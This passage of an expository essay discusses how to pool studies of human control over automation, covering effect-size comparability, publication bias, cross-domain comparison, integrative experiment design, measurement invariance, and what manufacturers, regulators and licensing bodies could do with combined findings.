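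The same procedure works for correlations within people if the weight is N(k − 1) − 2, where N is the number of people and k is the number of drives per person. For 24 drivers with eight drives each, the weight is 166. As with power calculations, this assumes that the link is about the same in everyone.

### Why the published slopes don't fit

The driving study's own result can't go into this calculation, because −0.34 is a regression slope, and its size depends on what else is in the model. Suppose that conflict and maximum torque each correlate at −0.30 with feeling understood and at 0.60 with each other. With all variables in standard deviations, a model with conflict alone gives it a slope of −0.30. A model with both gives:

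$$\frac{-0.30 - (-0.30)(0.60)}{1 - 0.60^2} = -0.19$$

Two groups could therefore publish slopes of −0.30 and −0.19 from identical data, and a meta-analyst would wrongly conclude that their findings about drivers conflicted. Adding seven more metrics makes the slope even harder to compare. The units can also differ between studies, since the size of a "standard deviation of conflict" depends on the sample.

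Researchers can combine findings by fitting the same model to the raw data from every study. The driving study's data are public, so anyone can do this with them, and can also calculate a simple within-person correlation to pool with those from other studies. Both may be impossible for a study that published only a table of slopes.

### The studies that nobody sees

Pooling can't correct a biased collection of results. Suppose the true correlation is −0.24 and many groups test it with 24 drivers each. With that sample size, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.40 to be significant, and only about one study in five would find one that large. If journals published only those studies, the published correlations would average about −0.50, twice the true value. Pooling ten of them would produce a narrow interval around −0.50 that excluded the true value.

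Meta-analysts have ways of correcting for such bias, but Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, point out that these corrections depend on assumptions nobody can test. They describe a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies of "nudges", small changes in how people are offered a choice. Critics objected that it had not adequately addressed publication bias, poor studies and differences between studies.

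A knowledge base for human control could avoid some of this because it would start almost empty. Researchers could create an entry when they register a study and fill in every field except the result. If the study went unpublished, nothing would force them to add the result, but others would see that it was missing and know whom to ask.

### Can a steering wheel be compared with a hospital bed?

Torque conflict is measured in squared newton metres, and triage compliance as a share of 16 decisions. Correlations have no units, so one from a car can be averaged with one from a hospital, but the result may mean nothing. Researchers expect torque conflict to lower the feeling of control, and compliance, if anything, to go with a stronger feeling of control. Correlations of −0.30 in the car and +0.30 in the hospital would both match these expectations, yet they would average to zero. Reversing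 the sign of the car correlation would give an average of 0.30, but that treats pushing against a steering wheel as the opposite of following medical guidelines.

Correlations also depend on how much a metric varies within a study. If conflict correlates at 0.40 with a rating in one study, the same relationship would give a correlation of only 0.21 in a second study where conflict varies half as much. There is no common scale for comparing that variation between a triage task with 16 patients and a drive past nine vehicles.

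The cautious approach is to pool findings only within a domain. One reason for caution is Van den Bosch and colleagues' argument that no team design is best everywhere, because the best design depends on the task, its constraints, the workload and the values at stake. But domain is only a rough guide to which studies are comparable. The triage and firefighting experiments took their statements from the same questionnaire, and may have more in common than two driving experiments, one about steering and one about braking. Pooling within domains would also leave most domains with only one or two studies for years.

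Researchers could also sort metrics into the classes of opportunity, exercise, effect and outcome, and compare the classes. Torque conflict is a metric of exercise and compliance is a metric of outcome, so averaging them wouldn't make sense. But researchers could test whether felt control follows metrics of effect more closely than metrics of exercise, in both cars and hospitals. Calvert considered earlier frameworks for weapons and driving too specific to apply easily to other systems, and offers a general one. Researchers could use it to record who in the chain of control each metric concerns. The framework helps them describe two systems in the same terms, but doesn't make measurements from the two equivalent.

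Classes of metrics can be compared only if each class has been studied in several domains. If all the metrics of effect came from cars and all the metrics of outcome from hospitals, a difference between the classes might be due to differences between driving and medicine.

Researchers studying trust in automation have faced a similar problem. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Hancock and colleagues sorted influences on people's trust in robots into those of the human, the robot and the surroundings. The robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest links with trust. Using broad classes allowed them to combine findings about very different robots. A similar analysis of human control would need to record how many studies stand behind each class, because a class can look unimportant when few people have studied it. An engineer also can't tell from a finding about "performance"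 which aspect of performance to change.

### Varying the scenario inside one large study

In 1973, the psychologist Allen Newell complained that his colleagues were playing "twenty questions with nature", settling one either-or question at a time in the hope that the answers would eventually fit together. He doubted this would work, even with another 300 papers as good as those he had just read. Almaatouq and colleagues agree. Their main example is a century of experiments on whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone. The results conflict, and the experiments differ in so many unrecorded ways that nobody can work out why.

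*Integrative experiment design* is a proposal to plan how experiments will be compared before collecting any data. Researchers list every feature of the task, the setting and the participants that might affect the results. Each feature is a dimension of a *design space*, and each possible experiment is a point in that space. Researchers run a sample of these experiments, fit a model that predicts the results of the others, test those predictions with new experiments and update the model. Eight yes-or-no features give 2⁸ = 256 possible experiments, and 20 give more than a million, so the model has to learn from a small fraction of them.

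Combining many small experiments can show when an effect occurs, as research on subliminal cues did. An earlier experiment had found that cues people could not consciously see influenced whether they worked quickly or carefully. Another group then varied 16 features of the task in nearly 5,000 small experiments, including features nobody thought important, such as the colour of the cue. The cues had an effect only when people could consciously see them.

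The first full demonstration concerned *public goods games*, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each player gains by holding back. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 versions with 7,100 participants. Allowing players to punish one another raised the group's welfare by up to 43% in some versions and lowered it by up to 44% in others, so the average effect over all versions would have been a poor estimate of the effect in any one of them.

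MIT Sloan's press release *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) reports that whether players could communicate was about three times as important as any other feature of the game for predicting the effect of punishment. The models also predicted results in new versions of the game more accurately than laypeople and researchers did. Almaatouq warns in the release of a large gap between such games and real settings, and advises policymakers to run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about. A company that wanted to apply driving-simulator results to real roads would face the same gap.

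### Objections to the large study

Critics published their objections alongside the proposal. Musslick and four co-authors fear that researchers would commit too early to familiar kinds of experiment and stop looking for better ones. *Sampling complex social and behavioral phenomena* (2024) questions how far earlier literature can supply the right dimensions. Both worries apply to human control. A list drawn from the existing experiments would contain many dimensions like steering torque and bed shortages, and might leave out what matters to someone supervising a power station.

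Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the list of dimensions doesn't have to be right at the start. If two experiments at the same point give different results, the list is missing an important dimension. If experiments at distant points always agree, the dimensions on which they differ may not matter.

That reply works less well against an objection by Vaynberg, Hoffman, Wallis and Weisberg, who point out that two groups may use the same word for different concepts. Researchers would then place their experiments at the same point even though they had measured different things. The questions about control in the triage and driving studies already come close to having this problem. If two such studies disagreed, the disagreement would look like a missing dimension, and researchers could spend a long time searching for it. They need to settle what their questions measure before they map where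 the answers change.

Cost is another difficulty. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that an ordinary paper takes about $100,000 of labour and only $1,000 of data collection. A hundred papers would therefore cost over $10 million, and they estimate that one integrative study could replace them for about $2 million. That may be right for short online tasks, but a driving simulator takes one person at a time, and George and colleagues needed 90 minutes for each participant. At that rate, 7,100 participants would take 10,650 hours, or about five years on one simulator running 40 hours a week.

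The delivery robots suit the method better, because their operator works at a screen anyway. The company could vary six features, each with two settings:

- the design (*veto* or *consent*)
- who is right (the operator or the robot)
- whether the robot gives a warning
- how many other robots need help
- how much time there is to act
- whether a mistake would startle or injure the pedestrian

That makes 64 versions. If 480 people each completed eight of them, every version would have 60 runs. The researchers could fit their model to 48 versions and use it to predict how closely ratings of "I had enough time" follow usable time in the other 16. If the predictions failed, the link would depend on something the model had missed, and the researchers should not assume that it held for a new design.

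### What laboratories can already share

Much of the equipment for comparable studies exists. George and colleagues set up their experiment in JOAN, an open-source framework for studying people and automated vehicles in a virtual-reality simulator. JOAN runs on CARLA, an open driving simulator, so another laboratory could start from the same software instead of building its own simulated road. Steering wheels would still feel different across laboratories, so each group would have to report the forces its wheel produced.

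Van den Bosch and colleagues ran the triage experiment in a *test bed*, a reusable simulated environment for studying how people and AI agents work together. They chose team designs that other researchers often propose, so a laboratory studying air traffic control could build the same designs without copying the hospital setting. The group behind the public goods study developed Empirica, an open-source platform for online experiments with many people, which other researchers also use.

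Shared tools also make replication easier, but researchers disagree about how much to replicate. Almaatouq and colleagues would rather spend money on sampling new versions than on copying old experiments exactly, because an exact copy gives information about only one point. *Sampling complex social and behavioral phenomena* objects that random errors and the biases of particular laboratories are hard to measure without replication. If every laboratory ran a different version, nobody could tell an effect of the version from an effect of the laboratory.

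There is a good case for doing some of both in studies of human control. Each research group could run one common scenario, such as the missed motorcyclist, for part of its sessions and new versions for the rest. Running the common scenario would also test whether the link between conflict and feeling understood holds for new drivers.

### When the same rating means different things

Suppose students rate their control at 7 and professional drivers at 5. The professionals may have had less control, or they may simply be stricter. To find out, researchers could show both groups a recording of the same drive and ask how much control the driver had. If the students answer 8 and the professionals 6, the two-point gap probably comes from how the groups use the scale. Van den Bosch and colleagues also cite evidence that people differ in how much they believe they can control machines, and that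 this belief affects how much control they report.

A constant difference in how strictly people rate has little effect on correlations within each person, but a difference in how they understand the question is more harmful. If one group reads "responsible" as referring to its role and another reads it as blame, their correlations describe two separate things. With several statements per concept, statisticians can check whether the statements relate to one another in the same way in each group, a property called *measurement invariance*. They can't do this for the driving study, which used a single statement for each perception. Translation adds to the problem, so the base should include the question in the language that participants read.

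People also change as they get used to a system. In the simulator, one participant felt more responsible partly because they had never driven such a system before. That feeling may fade after a month of commuting, and the link between ratings and behaviour may then weaken or strengthen. George and colleagues warn that drivers' new habits and updates to the automation can combine in unforeseen ways and weaken human control. Each entry should therefore record how long participants had used the system and which software version it ran.

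Combining a hundred 90-minute experiments would give a very precise estimate of how people respond in their first 90 minutes, but no number of them could measure how those responses change over weeks. For that, researchers would have to repeat the same test with the same drivers, for example in the first, fourth and twelfth week.

### What manufacturers, regulators and licensing bodies could do with it

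If the pooled correlation of −0.24 came from real studies, a manufacturer could use it to decide what to test first. If a prototype produced much more torque conflict than similar cars, engineers would have a reason to ask drivers early whether they felt understood. They could also use the collected studies to plan a large enough test and choose questions that had worked elsewhere. They would still need to test their own car, because a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between drivers. The correlation also wouldn't show that reducing conflict makes drivers feel understood, unless the collected studies included experiments that varied the conflict.

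Regulators might benefit most from the standard definitions. If every manufacturer used the same scenario, question and metric, a regulator could see whether a new design did much worse than existing ones. The combined findings would still not establish what value of the metric is acceptable, and making the metric a requirement could stop it from correlating with the ratings. For example, if manufacturers reduced torque conflict just by making the wheel yield to very light pressure, the old correlation might no longer apply to their cars.

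A licensing body could use combined findings to learn which scenarios distinguish skilled operators from unskilled ones, and how well people usually do with automation that supports them. But it should not judge individuals by a pooled correlation. A correlation of −0.24 implies that about three in ten drivers whose torque conflict is two standard deviations above average would still feel better understood than the average driver. An examiner who failed candidates for fighting the wheel would fail those drivers too, along with any who fought it to keep the car from hitting a motorcyclist.
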